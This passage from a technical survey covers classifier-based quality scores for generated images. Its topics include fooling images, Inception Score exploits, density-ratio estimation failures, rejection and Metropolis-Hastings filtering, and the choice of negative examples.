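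A generator can also score high while producing bad images. Ravuri and Vinyals describe one that sometimes returns real data and otherwise returns noise that looks nothing like it. A classifier trained on this mixture can still learn to label real photographs correctly. The test uses only real photographs, so the noise does not lower the score.

### Fooling images and record scores

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that object classifiers would label with high confidence. They had hoped the images would be recognisable.

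Their evolutionary algorithm kept the highest-scoring image for each class. At every step it randomly altered one of these images, then used the altered version to replace the stored image for any class in which it scored higher. One version of the algorithm started from random noise and changed pixels directly. Another evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns. People had already used such networks to evolve recognisable pictures by selecting images by hand, so this version could produce them.

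Both versions of the search soon found images that a classifier of handwritten digits labelled with 99.99% confidence, though none of them looked like digits. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the small training set was to blame, so they repeated the search with AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The version that changed pixels directly was less successful this time. Its median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although its images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99%. The pattern-making version reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural images.

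Many of these patterns contain a recognizable feature of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, but no ball. The evolutionary algorithm can raise the score by producing only the features that distinguish baseballs from the other classes, without the rest of the ball. Many images repeat such a feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence a little.

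One possible remedy is to train the classifier on the fooling images as an extra class. This did not help the digit classifier, even after 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. It did help on ImageNet, where the median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned the new class to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had evolved with the same kind of pattern-making network. It had apparently learned to detect how the images were made rather than whether they were recognisable.

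Barratt and Sharma used a similar method on the Inception Score. They started with random noise, chose a class, and made 100 small changes to the pixels, each in the direction that raised the network's probability for that class. They repeated this with new noise for each image, cycling through all 1,000 classes. The images satisfy both parts of the formula because the network is confident about each one and every class appears equally often. They look like noise but score 986. Real ImageNet photographs scored about 64 in the same paper, and the highest published scores for generators at the time were around 10. When Barratt and Sharma started from a Wasserstein GAN's images instead, the altered versions scored 900 but looked no more natural.

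Nobody would submit such images as an honest result. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* had already warned that optimising the score directly would produce adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead a network. But Barratt and Sharma point out that developers also optimise the score indirectly when they use it to choose a model or decide when to stop training.

Generators can also get misleading scores without anyone searching for an exploit. *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* (2017) reports a face generator with an Inception Score of 2.58, against 3.29 for real faces, although most of its images were severely broken. Versions that produced better faces scored lower. The score is especially unsuitable for faces, which are far from what the Inception network learned to classify.

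### Why an ideal classifier can be wrong

An object classifier, like a real-versus-generated classifier, estimates relative densities. Its probability for "baseball" depends on how common an image is among photographs of baseballs relative to photographs of the other 999 classes. An image filled with red stitches can therefore score highly as a baseball even if it is extremely unlike any photograph of one, provided it is even less like photographs of the other classes.

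A small example shows that the same problem affects an ideal real-versus-generated classifier. Suppose each "image" is a single number x. The real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and the negatives follow N(2, 1). The density ratio is

p(x)/q(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 2)²/2) = exp(2 − 2x),

so the ideal output is

D(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(2x − 2)).

D is 0.5 at x = 1, halfway between the means. It is 0.88 at x = 0, the most typical real value, and 0.9997 at x = −3, which is unusual for real data. At x = −10 the ratio is e²², about 3.6 billion, and D differs from 1 by less than one part in a billion.

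Yet −10 is extremely unlikely under both distributions. Even the real one would produce a value that low less than once in 10²³ draws. If x must have come from one of the two, the classifier is correct, because the real distribution is far more likely to be the source. But an evaluator who wants to know whether x is a good sample has no reason to assume that x came from either. More data or a larger network would not fix this, because the formula already describes a perfect classifier.

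The score also depends on which side the strange value falls. At x = +12, which is as far from the negatives' mean as −10 is from the real mean, D is practically 0. Suppose x measured the smoothness of an image, and a generator's images tended to be slightly too smooth. The ideal classifier would give its highest scores to images far harsher than any photograph, and a search for high scores would lead to those images.

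Barratt and Sharma give a similar example for the Inception Score. Their real data come from two overlapping normal distributions, one for each class, with means −1 and 1. The generator with the best possible score outputs only minus infinity and plus infinity, since those values make the class certain. Even a uniform distribution from −100 to 100 scores higher than the real data.

If 1% of the negatives came from a much broader distribution, such as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, the ideal score at −10 would drop to practically zero. Nguyen and colleagues suggest instead modeling the density of the images as well as the classes, and discounting a confident label when that density is low. However, Ravuri and Vinyals note that density models often give higher likelihoods to images from outside their training domain than to images from within it.

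### Where training has little influence

A trained network may not follow the ideal formula so far from the data. Training places no constraint on the output where both densities are zero. In the two-Gaussian example the densities are positive everywhere, but an example near −10 will never appear in practice, so training puts little constraint on the output there. Two networks could have identical training losses and accuracies, yet one might output 0.99 at −10 and the other 0.01. Testing on held-out examples would not reveal the difference, because they come from the same distributions as the training data. The output at −10 depends on the network's architecture, its random starting weights and the details of training.

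Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to score highly on one AlexNet, then tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights. The two networks agreed on the most likely class for about 64% of the images, far more than chance, so they had learned many of the same features. But both were at least 99% confident about only 6% of the images. Averaging the scores of several networks might therefore remove some accidental high scores, but not all of them. Images evolved against the average of three networks with different architectures still reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

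### Why ReLU networks become certain

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common kind of network makes confident predictions on inputs far from its training data. A noncommittal output would be preferable there, because the training data doesn't constrain the network in that region.

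A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network made of these units and linear layers divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Inside each region, the network's output before it is converted to a probability is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

Now take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α, so that the input moves along a straight ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good. For a real-versus-generated classifier, the output from then on is

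f(αx) = α(v·x) + a, with D = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)),

where v holds the region's weights and a is its constant. Unless v·x is exactly zero, f grows without limit in one direction, and D approaches either 1 or 0. For example, if v·x = 0.1 and a = 0, D is 0.993 at α = 50 and 0.99995 at α = 100.

The theorem covers any number of classes. Along almost every ray, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the final region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. The proof also covers convolutional and residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling, but it requires the network to be piecewise linear, so it doesn't apply to networks with smooth activation functions.

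Dividing f by a constant, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, only moves the effect farther from the training data. The effect depends on the network's architecture. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which add up bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. These functions shrink toward zero with distance, so a two-class network of this kind gives each class a probability of about 0.5 far from the data.

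Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem, which lets pixel values grow without limit, doesn't directly apply to image files, which store each value in a fixed range such as 0 to 1. They therefore tested four classifiers on images within the permitted range. They took random noise images, multiplied each by the smallest α that produced 99.9% confidence, and then moved the pixel values back into the range. The median α varied from 1.5 for a classifier of MNIST digits to 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. After the values were moved back, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of the images.

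Classifiers also gave high confidence to unfamiliar images that had not been rescaled. The classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise. Hein and colleagues then altered each noise image to maximise the classifier's confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. The average confidence rose to 1.00 for all four classifiers. When they used confidence to separate CIFAR-10 test images from this optimised noise, the AUC was 0.035, so the noise nearly always received higher confidence than the real images.

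Training the network to be unsure about noise lowered its confidence mostly on noise. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on ordinary noise fell to 0.10, which is complete uncertainty with ten classes, but on optimised noise it was still 0.985. When Hein and colleagues trained on optimised noise as well, average confidence on it fell to 0.11, but the average on CIFAR-100 photographs, whose classes are different, stayed at 0.76.

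These were all object classifiers, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a real-versus-generated classifier. But the experiments do answer the objection about bounded pixels, because they show that the permitted range contains many images far enough from the training data to get misleadingly high scores.

### The density chasm

A classifier's estimate of the density ratio can also be badly wrong for images much like its training examples. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that this happens when the positive and negative sets hardly overlap, which they call the density-chasm problem. The sets are then so easy to tell apart that the classifier can be almost perfectly accurate even when its estimate is off by an enormous factor.

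If a real image's true ratio is e²⁰ (about 485 million) and a network estimates it as e¹⁰ (about 22,000), the estimate is too low by a factor of 22,000. But both ratios correspond to outputs above 0.9999, and the loss on this image differs by only 0.00005, so the image provides almost no training signal to correct the error. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates this with a one-parameter model, whose loss becomes flatter around the correct value as the two distributions move apart.

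Rhodes and colleagues measured the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average logarithm of the ratio over real data, in nats. They found that estimates usually worked well below about 20 nats and were often severely inaccurate above that. For two normal distributions with variance 1, a gap of 20 nats means that their means are about 6.3 apart and the ideal classifier is 99.9% accurate. Images can easily exceed this gap because small differences add up over many pixels. A 32-by-32 colour image contains 3,072 values. If these were independent and a generator shifted each one by a fifth of its standard deviation, the gap would be 61 nats.

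To find the cause, Rhodes and colleagues used a simple problem with few other possible sources of error. They compared a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 to one with standard deviation 0.000001. Their classifier had the correct mathematical form and a single unknown parameter, which they estimated by trying a grid of values. With 10,000 samples, the best-fitting value was still far from the true one, so a finite sample was enough to cause the failure. Collecting more data is an inefficient remedy, because the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

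This is a serious problem for anyone who ranks individual images. In the earlier two-sample tests, pixel classifiers separated DCGAN images from photographs almost perfectly, so the gap between the two distributions was probably well beyond 20 nats. The classifiers could be trusted to label similar images "real" or "generated", but differences between two generated images' scores might mean very little.

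The solution that Rhodes and colleagues propose is to replace one easy classification with several harder ones. They create a chain of intermediate distributions p₁, p₂ and so on between the real data p₀ and the negatives pₘ, and use the identity

p₀/pₘ = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (pₘ₋₁/pₘ).

One way to make the intermediate samples is to blend a random real example x₀ with a random negative one xₘ:

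xₖ = √(1 − αₖ²) x₀ + αₖ xₘ,

with αₖ rising from 0 to 1 along the chain. A classifier then learns to separate each pair of neighbouring distributions. Neighbours overlap heavily, so the classifier has to estimate each ratio properly to do well, and the product of these ratios gives the one that the researcher wanted.

On the toy problem, the chain was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000. On 320-dimensional normal distributions, it stayed accurate up to gaps of about 80 nats, while a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats. Rhodes and colleagues also used both methods to build generators of handwritten digits from real digits and Gaussian noise. The chain's generator had a better likelihood, by roughly 360 nats per image, and produced much more coherent samples.

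The chain has its own out-of-distribution problem. Each classifier trains on two neighbouring distributions, but scoring an image means running every classifier in the chain on it. A classifier from the middle of the chain trains only on blends, which may look nothing like a clean photograph. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but did not find that it caused problems in their experiments. They guessed that sharing most of the network between the classifiers helped, and called for further study.

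The mismatch did cause problems in later tests by Srivastava, Han and colleagues, including Rhodes and Gutmann, in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023). In one test, two narrow normal distributions were 200 nats apart. A single classifier estimated the gap at 22 nats, and the chain estimated it at 136. When the distributions were 356 nats apart, the single classifier's estimate was 20 and the chain's was 208. The chain's estimates were much closer than the single classifier's, but still far too low.

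They propose training one classifier to separate the real data, the negatives and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. The classifier trains on examples from all of these regions, and comparing its outputs for "real" and "negative" gives the ratio wherever any of the distributions has density. This gave 203 and 360 nats in the same two tests. However, the error has no guaranteed bound, and performance depends heavily on the choice of auxiliary distribution. That choice is easy in one dimension, where a broad distribution covers everything, but much harder for images.

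Blending has a related weakness, according to *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025). If the two distributions barely overlap, the ratio of their densities is ill-defined, and fixed blends may leave part of the space between them uncovered. The paper adds randomness to the path between the distributions and proves that this covers at least as much of the space as fixed blends do.

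In the two-Gaussian example, the correct ratio at x = −10 is 3.6 billion, so a better estimate of the ratio doesn't remove the problem. The extra class of Srivastava and colleagues could help in another way. If the auxiliary distribution were a standard Cauchy, a very heavy-tailed distribution that they use in their one-dimensional tests, an ideal three-way classifier would assign −10 to the auxiliary class with near certainty. The ratio would still favour "real" over "negative", but the third output would show that the sample probably came from neither.

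## 2018 to 2022: scoring and filtering single samples

After training a GAN, developers normally keep the generator and throw the discriminator away. In late 2018, three groups proposed using the discriminator as a filter instead, by generating many images, scoring each one and keeping only some of them. This can improve the output without changing the generator.

Training already passes the discriminator's information on to the generator, so it is not obvious why filtering samples with the discriminator should help. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) suggests that recognising a flaw may be easier for a network than producing images without it, and that developers may stop training too early.

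### Rejection sampling

The obvious filter discards every image below a certain score. Azadi and colleagues instead use rejection sampling, an older statistical method that keeps each image with a probability proportional to its density ratio. If M is the largest ratio among all the images the generator can produce, the acceptance probability is

a(x) = p(x) / (M q(x)).

For example, suppose 10% of real portraits show glasses but only 1% of generated ones do, and that the generator otherwise matches the real distribution. The ratio is 10 for a portrait with glasses and 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, for one without. M is 10, so the filter keeps every portrait with glasses and 9.1% of the others. Out of 1,000 generated portraits, it keeps about 10 with glasses and 90 without, which matches the 10% among real portraits. A filter that discarded every image with a ratio below 1 would keep only the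 portraits with glasses.

The discriminator's output gives the ratio, as D(x)/(1 − D(x)). M, the largest ratio, is harder to find because nobody can check every possible image. Azadi and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 generated images and raised the estimate whenever a later image had a larger ratio.

Azadi and colleagues first tried the method on a GAN trained to imitate 25 clusters of points in a plane. The filter raised the share of points close to a cluster from 70% to 90% and lost no clusters. A hard threshold with the same acceptance rate lost 5 of the 25. When they also skipped the extra training they normally gave the discriminator, the threshold lost 21.

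On ImageNet, the filter improved the Inception Score of a Self-Attention GAN, a leading generator at the time, from 62.36 to 76.08 and its FID from 14.79 to 13.57. The gain in Inception Score is hard to interpret because BigGAN-deep could raise that score by giving up variety. The gain in FID is smaller but more convincing. Azadi and colleagues also found that, out of 50,000 images, the 100 with the highest acceptance probabilities were considerably better than the 100 with the lowest.

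### The effect of one wrong ratio

Since M is a maximum, one overestimated ratio can make the filter reject nearly every image. If M is 10, the filter keeps an image with a ratio of 4 with a probability of 4/10, or 40%. If the classifier then wrongly gives one odd image a ratio of 1,000, M rises to 1,000 and the probability for the first image falls to 0.4%, while the filter always keeps the odd image. True ratios average 1 over a generator's own output, so the overall acceptance rate is 1/M, and it falls from one image in 10 to one in 1,000.

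These errors become more likely as the filter gets more images to choose from. If one generated image in 10,000 gets an undeserved top score, the filter will pick such an image 0.1% of the time when choosing from 10 images and 63% of the time when choosing from 10,000.

M can also be huge without any error, because density ratios vary enormously in high dimensions. Before any correction, 98.9% of the generated images in one of Azadi and colleagues' trials had an acceptance probability below 1 in 10,000. They therefore convert each probability a to its log-odds,

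F = log(a / (1 − a)),

subtract a constant γ, and convert the result back to a probability. On ImageNet, they set γ to the 80th percentile of F in each batch, so an image at that percentile has a 50% chance of acceptance.

If the image with a ratio of 4 is at the 80th percentile, its probability of being kept rises from 0.4% to 50%. An image with a ratio of 1 goes from 0.1% to 20%, and one with a ratio of 40 goes from 4% to 91%. The order stays the same, but the image with a ratio of 40 is now only 1.8 times as likely to be kept as the one with a ratio of 4, when it should be ten times as likely. Kinds of image that the generator makes far too rarely therefore remain too rare among the kept images.

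Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, found a better correction, which multiplies every acceptance probability by a constant c and caps the result at 1:

a(x) = min(1, c p(x) / (M q(x))).

With M = 1,000 and c = 100, the image with a ratio of 4 again has a 40% chance of being kept, and the filter keeps every image with a ratio of 10 or more. They proved that, if the ratios are correct, no other rule with the same acceptance rate brings the output closer to the real data, by any of a broad family of distance measures. On a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, keeping a quarter of the images improved FID from 1.97 to 1.57. Recall, a measure of how much of the real data's variety the images cover, hardly changed.

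### Metropolis-Hastings and calibration

Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, avoid M by comparing images with each other. Their method starts with a real image as the current image x. At each step, the generator proposes a new image x′, which replaces the current one with probability

min(1, r(x′)/r(x)),

where r is the density ratio. After 640 steps, the method outputs the current image. If no proposal has replaced the real image by then, it starts again from a generated one. Neklyudov, Egorov and Vetrov (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings View on Variational Inference and Adversarial Training*, independently proposed using the generator and discriminator in this way, and reported improvements even for BigGAN.

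An odd image with a false ratio of 1,000 now affects only the chains in which it appears, but it is hard to replace in those chains. If the other ratios average 1, each proposal has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of replacing it. A chain that accepts the odd image with 320 steps left therefore has at least a 73% chance of returning it.

Turner and colleagues object that the γ correction gives the wrong distribution even with a perfect discriminator. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional example in which the real data form four clusters and the generator misses one, except for a few samples from its tail. Their method recovered the missing cluster almost completely, but rejection sampling with γ missed it.

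Their method needs accurate ratios, though, and a discriminator that ranks images well can still have badly distorted probabilities. If it outputs 0.99 where the correct value is 0.9, the ratio becomes 99 instead of 9. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the images it scores at 0.8 are real. To test this, Turner and colleagues took N held-out images, with y = 1 for a real image and y = 0 for a generated one, and computed

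Z = Σ(y − D(x)) / √(Σ D(x)(1 − D(x))).

For a calibrated classifier, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±2 or ±3 suggest poor calibration. For a DCGAN trained on CIFAR-10, Z ranged from −77.57 to 48.98 over the first 60 passes through the data.

Their remedy is to hold out some real images, for example 10% of the training set, and add an equal number of generated ones. They then fit a simple curve that converts the discriminator's score into the observed frequency of real images. The discriminator must not have trained on these images, because its scores for training images may be far too confident. After calibration, Z stayed between −2.91 and 3.60. The same procedure turns a Wasserstein critic's output into a probability.

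Calibration only holds on average, so it doesn't guarantee a correct score for any particular image. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated on an even mix of real and generated images, but useless as a filter. A rising calibration curve also preserves the order of the scores, so an odd image with the highest raw score still ranks first. But calibration can reduce how much the classifier overrates that image. If 90% of the highest-scoring held-out images are real, a curve that matches these frequencies gives the odd image a ratio of about 9 instead of 1,000.

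On CIFAR-10, the DCGAN's Inception Score was 2.88 without a filter, 2.98 with rejection sampling, 3.11 with the Metropolis-Hastings method and 3.38 with Metropolis-Hastings plus calibration. Turner and colleagues also asked five people to label faces from a progressive GAN, an early generator of high-resolution portraits, as warped or acceptable. The faces formed 16 pairs, each with one unfiltered face and one that the method had selected. Exactly one face was warped in five pairs, and each time it was the unfiltered one. The difference is statistically significant, but 16 pairs is a very small sample.

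### Filters with a poor classifier

In *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks*, Ding, Wang and Welch (2019) retested both filters on CIFAR-10 and found that they barely helped. They also tried a new classifier trained on pixels, and a small network that estimates the density ratio from the features of a ResNet-34 trained to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives FIDs from their own implementation, in which real test images score 0.13.

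| Filter | DCGAN | Wasserstein GAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.01 | 2.94 |
| Discriminator rejection sampling | 2.93 | 2.95 |
| Metropolis-Hastings | 2.98 | 2.95 |
| Rejection sampling, new pixel classifier | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| Rejection sampling, ratio from features | 1.66 | 1.77 |

Ding and colleagues attribute the poor results of the first two filters to discriminators that are far from ideal. The failure of the new pixel classifier is consistent with the density-chasm problem. Classifying features instead of pixels improved the results greatly, but FID also compares features from an object-recognition network, so it may favour this method.

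A classifier can also reject a good image because of a trivial artefact. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, ranked generated handwritten characters by their estimated ratios. Most of the lowest-ranked characters were poor, but some were reasonable, including one with a tiny blurry speck beside it. They suspect that the classifier identified this character as generated because of the speck.

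Grover and colleagues weight each image by its ratio instead of discarding images. One way to limit extreme weights is to raise them all to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a ratio of 1,000 becomes about 32 and a ratio of 4 becomes 2. A character classifier trained on real examples alone was 66.0% accurate. Adding unweighted generated examples made no difference, but adding weighted ones raised its accuracy to 68.2%.

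### LGSQE

*LGSQE* ("lightweight generated sample quality evaluation"; Zhao, Magoulianitis and colleagues, 2022) trains a small classifier from scratch for each generator, instead of taking one from a GAN, and uses its output directly as an image's quality score. It labels real images 0 and generated images 1, so a lower score is better.

The method breaks each image into small overlapping blocks and summarises them with a variant of principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation without a neural network. This gives about 3,500 features for a CIFAR-10 image. The method then tests how well each feature alone separates real from generated images and keeps the best 800. A set of decision trees combines these into a score. The whole evaluation took two to three minutes, compared with 122 minutes for FID on 10,000 pairs of images.

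The classifier's accuracy also serves as a score for the generator, much as in a classifier two-sample test. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95% for a DCGAN to 62% for StyleGAN-XL, the best of five generators, and accuracy and FID ranked the five in the same order. The results were less clear on MNIST, where the classifier was 99% accurate on two GANs with FIDs of 26.6 and 32.4, but 76% accurate on a third with an FID of 26.1.

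This is good evidence that LGSQE can rank generators, at least on CIFAR-10, but weak evidence about how well it scores single images. Zhao and colleagues show example images with very high and very low scores and say the scores clearly match visual quality. They also found that FID improved when they kept only the best-scoring images, which is more useful evidence because FID relies on a different network. They did not compare the scores with human ratings.

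Kolchinski and colleagues scored the quality of individual generated images in 2019, and a method called GIQA did so in 2020. Zhao and colleagues later described LGSQE as the first method to do this, to the best of their knowledge.

### Learning from human labels

Kolchinski and colleagues trained their model to predict whether a person would call a generated image real. The positive and negative examples are all generated images, labelled only by people's judgements, so an artefact that nobody can see should not lower the score.

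Researchers collected verdicts on 4,803 faces from two generators, ProGAN (the progressive GAN) and StyleGAN. For each image, they measured the distance from its features to the nearest features of a reference image at seven layers of Inception-v3. A logistic regression then combined the seven distances into a prediction. They tested each model on new images from both generators.

| Predictor | ProGAN images | StyleGAN images |
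|---|---|---|
| Model trained on ProGAN labels | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Model trained on StyleGAN labels | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Another person | 65.5% | 58.9% |
| Always the more common label | about 51% | about 62% |

The models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, even when tested on images from the other generator. But people called 62% of the StyleGAN images real, so always answering "real" would match their labels about 62% of the time if the test images had the same mix. The best model beat this by only about four percentage points. The result on ProGAN images is more impressive because their labels were almost evenly split.

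A model can also predict a person's judgment more accurately than two people agree with each other, so matching the human agreement rate doesn't mean that a model has learned everything predictable about human judgment. If 80% of people call an image real, two random people agree about it 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that predicts the majority verdict matches a random person's judgment 80% of the time.

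Kolchinski and colleagues also compared the models' scores with the average verdict of five people on each of 400 images. The rank correlation was about 0.45 for ProGAN images and 0.31 for StyleGAN images, whichever generator's labels the model had trained on. The ranking transferred well between generators, so the StyleGAN model's low accuracy on ProGAN images may come mainly from its tendency to predict that images look real. But both generators produce faces in the style of the same dataset, so this is an easy test of how the models handle unfamiliar images. Kolchinski and colleagues considered the accuracy too low for practical use and blamed inconsistent labels and a small dataset.

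### Scores without negative examples

Another way to score an image is to ask how typical it is, without any negative set. Xu, Le and Samaras (2024), in *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models*, do this with the image's latent code, the list of numbers that a generator turns into a picture. They compare the code z with N reference codes zᵢ, usually from training images, and compute

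score(z) = (1/N) Σ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / (2σ²)).

The score is high if many reference codes are close to z, and σ sets how close they must be. With σ = 20, the paper's usual choice, a code at distance 20 adds 0.61 to the sum and one at distance 60 adds 0.01. A code far from all the reference codes therefore scores close to zero, whereas a ReLU classifier could score it as almost certainly real.

The method is also fast because it can score an image from its code, before the generator produces the image. Scoring a code took 0.4 milliseconds, while generating an image with a diffusion model took 29 seconds. *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More* (Wang, 2025) similarly saves time by rejecting poor samples early in denoising.

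Xu and colleagues asked 12 people to choose the more realistic of two sets of nine images, and 11 chose the set with the higher density scores. High-scoring images also worked better as training examples for a classifier that learned new classes from one to five examples each.

But an unusual image can still be good. On a dataset of breast cancer tissue, the lowest-scoring images were mostly blank and showed no loss of visual quality. For StyleGAN models, the reference codes come from random inputs to the generator instead of real images. The score therefore measures only how typical an image is of the generator's own output, so an image with a common defect could score well.

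### Visible defects and missing variety

Selection works best when a generator makes both good and bad images and the classifier can tell them apart. For example, discarding images with warped faces improves a collection, but selection cannot remove a checkerboard pattern that appears in every image.

Filters that keep only the highest-scoring samples also tend to reduce variety. When Xu and colleagues kept a smaller share of 2,000 images, a larger proportion of the kept images were realistic by a standard measure, but they covered less of the real data. The researchers warn that such a filter may drop minority cases such as rare animals or uncommon medical conditions. A smaller σ reduces the problem because it gives more weight to small clusters of similar images.

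Rejection sampling with accurate ratios can restore variety, but only if the generator produces at least a few examples of what is missing. In the earlier example, it could correct a generator that drew glasses on 1% of its portraits instead of 10%, but not one that never drew them. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) makes the same criticism of accept-or-reject methods and proposes using the discriminator's gradient to alter the images instead. This can produce images the generator would not have made by itself, but it also optimises them directly to raise the classifier's score.

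## How the negative examples are chosen, from random noise to matched copies

A filter for one generator needs that generator's own images as negatives, because it has to estimate which kinds of image the generator makes too often. A more general quality score can use any negative set, and the choice determines which faults lower the score.

### Random noise

The cheapest negatives are random pixels. Noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical method from 2010, uses noise of this kind to fit a probability model to data. The noise has a known density q(x), such as a normal distribution, so a classifier D that separates data from noise also gives the density of the data:

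p(x) = q(x) D(x) / (1 − D(x)).

This helps with models whose formulas give only relative densities, because the classifier supplies the missing constant.

Noise is much less useful for judging pictures. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values in a photograph but not in noise, so a classifier can tell the two apart almost perfectly by checking only that. A portrait with three eyes passes this check as easily as a good one, and so does a plain grey square. The gap between photographs and noise is also far beyond the 20 nats or so at which density-ratio estimates tend to break down, so differences between the scores of two smooth images mean very little. In *Negative Data Augmentation*, Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021) argue that random noise is a valid source of negatives in most cases but not an informative one, and that negatives are informative when they lie close to the real data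 without overlapping it.

### The generator's own samples

A GAN's discriminator trains on its generator's current output, which is usually much closer to the real data than noise is. The discriminator can lose the ability to detect faults that the generator no longer produces, as seen in the tournament experiments.

Gu, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *GIQA*, kept the old faults in the negative set by saving images throughout a generator's training. They collected 200,000 StyleGAN images, 50 from each of 4,000 points in training, and assumed that quality improves with time. An image from iteration t out of T gets the quality label

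S = 0.9 t/T,

and a real image gets 1. An image from halfway through training is therefore worth 0.45, and nobody has to rate anything by hand.

These labels are noisy because a generator makes both good and bad images at every stage. So Gu and colleagues train eight classifiers with different thresholds instead of predicting the label directly. Each classifier treats images labelled at or above its threshold as positives and the rest as negatives. The lowest threshold separates only the crudest images from the rest. The highest is 1, so the eighth classifier separates real images from generated ones. The final score is the average of the eight outputs.

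Three people compared pairs of images, and the pairs on which all three agreed, roughly 1,000 per dataset, were used to test the score. A single real-versus-generated classifier chose the preferred image in 66.3% of the face pairs, 71.0% of the cat pairs and 76.8% of the street-scene pairs. The eight graded classifiers chose it in 73.1%, 83.1% and 88.6%. This is direct evidence that graded negatives bring a score closer to human judgment, although some of the test images came from partly trained generators, which may have favoured a method trained on such images. A method that uses no negatives did slightly better, at 76.4%, 84.6% and 89.5%. It fits a mixture of normal distributions to the features of real images and scores each generated image by its density under that mixture.

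The graded score largely misses faults that last until the end of training. If every StyleGAN image has a faint grid, then seven of the eight classifiers have the grid in both their positive and their negative sets, and only the eighth can use it to tell the two sets apart. This is an advantage if the grid is invisible, but a serious weakness if the persistent fault is a malformed ear.

The positive and negative examples can also both come from the generator. Naderiparizi, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Don't be so negative!*, assume access to an oracle, a procedure that checks whether a sample breaks a rule. One of their generators places cars on a road map, and the oracle checks whether any cars overlap or have left the road. They train a classifier on the generator's valid and invalid layouts, then use its gradient to steer the generator away from invalid ones. Since both sets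 come from the same generator, features common to all its samples cannot separate them, so the classifier has to learn what distinguishes layouts that break a rule. It learns nothing about rules that the oracle doesn't check. A program can rarely act as the oracle for photographs, but people can mark defects instead.

Invalid layouts are scarce, so Naderiparizi and colleagues train the classifier on equal numbers of valid and invalid layouts. Because a classifier's output depends on the proportions of its two training sets, they weight the two halves of the loss by the true shares of valid and invalid layouts. They prove that guidance from an ideal classifier with the right proportions makes the generator sample exactly from its original distribution restricted to valid samples, and they show that the wrong proportions can distort the result.

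### Unrelated real images

None of these negative sets covers images that the generator never makes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training on a large and varied collection of unrelated images in the hope that the network would learn to recognise other unfamiliar images too. They applied this to object classifiers, which should be unsure about an image that belongs to none of their classes. The training loss is

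E[−log f_y(x)] + λ E[H(U, f(x′))],

where f_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of an ordinary image x. The other term takes an outlier x′ and measures, by the cross-entropy H, how far the network's output is from U, equal probabilities for every class. For images, λ was 0.5.

The outliers used to train the CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and the unfamiliar test images came from other datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar test images, then measured the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged. Outlier exposure reduced this share from 34.9% to 9.5% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 62.7% to 38.5% for the CIFAR-100 classifier, which is still high.

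Variety in the negative examples seems to matter a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at recognising other kinds of outliers.

A real-versus-generated classifier can use the same idea by including outliers in its negative set. If a share w of the negatives are outliers, q becomes

q(x) = (1 − w) q_gen(x) + w q_out(x),

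and any image that is far more common among the outliers than in the real data gets a low score. In the earlier two-Gaussian example, a broad distribution making up only 1% of the negatives was enough to correct the score at x = −10.

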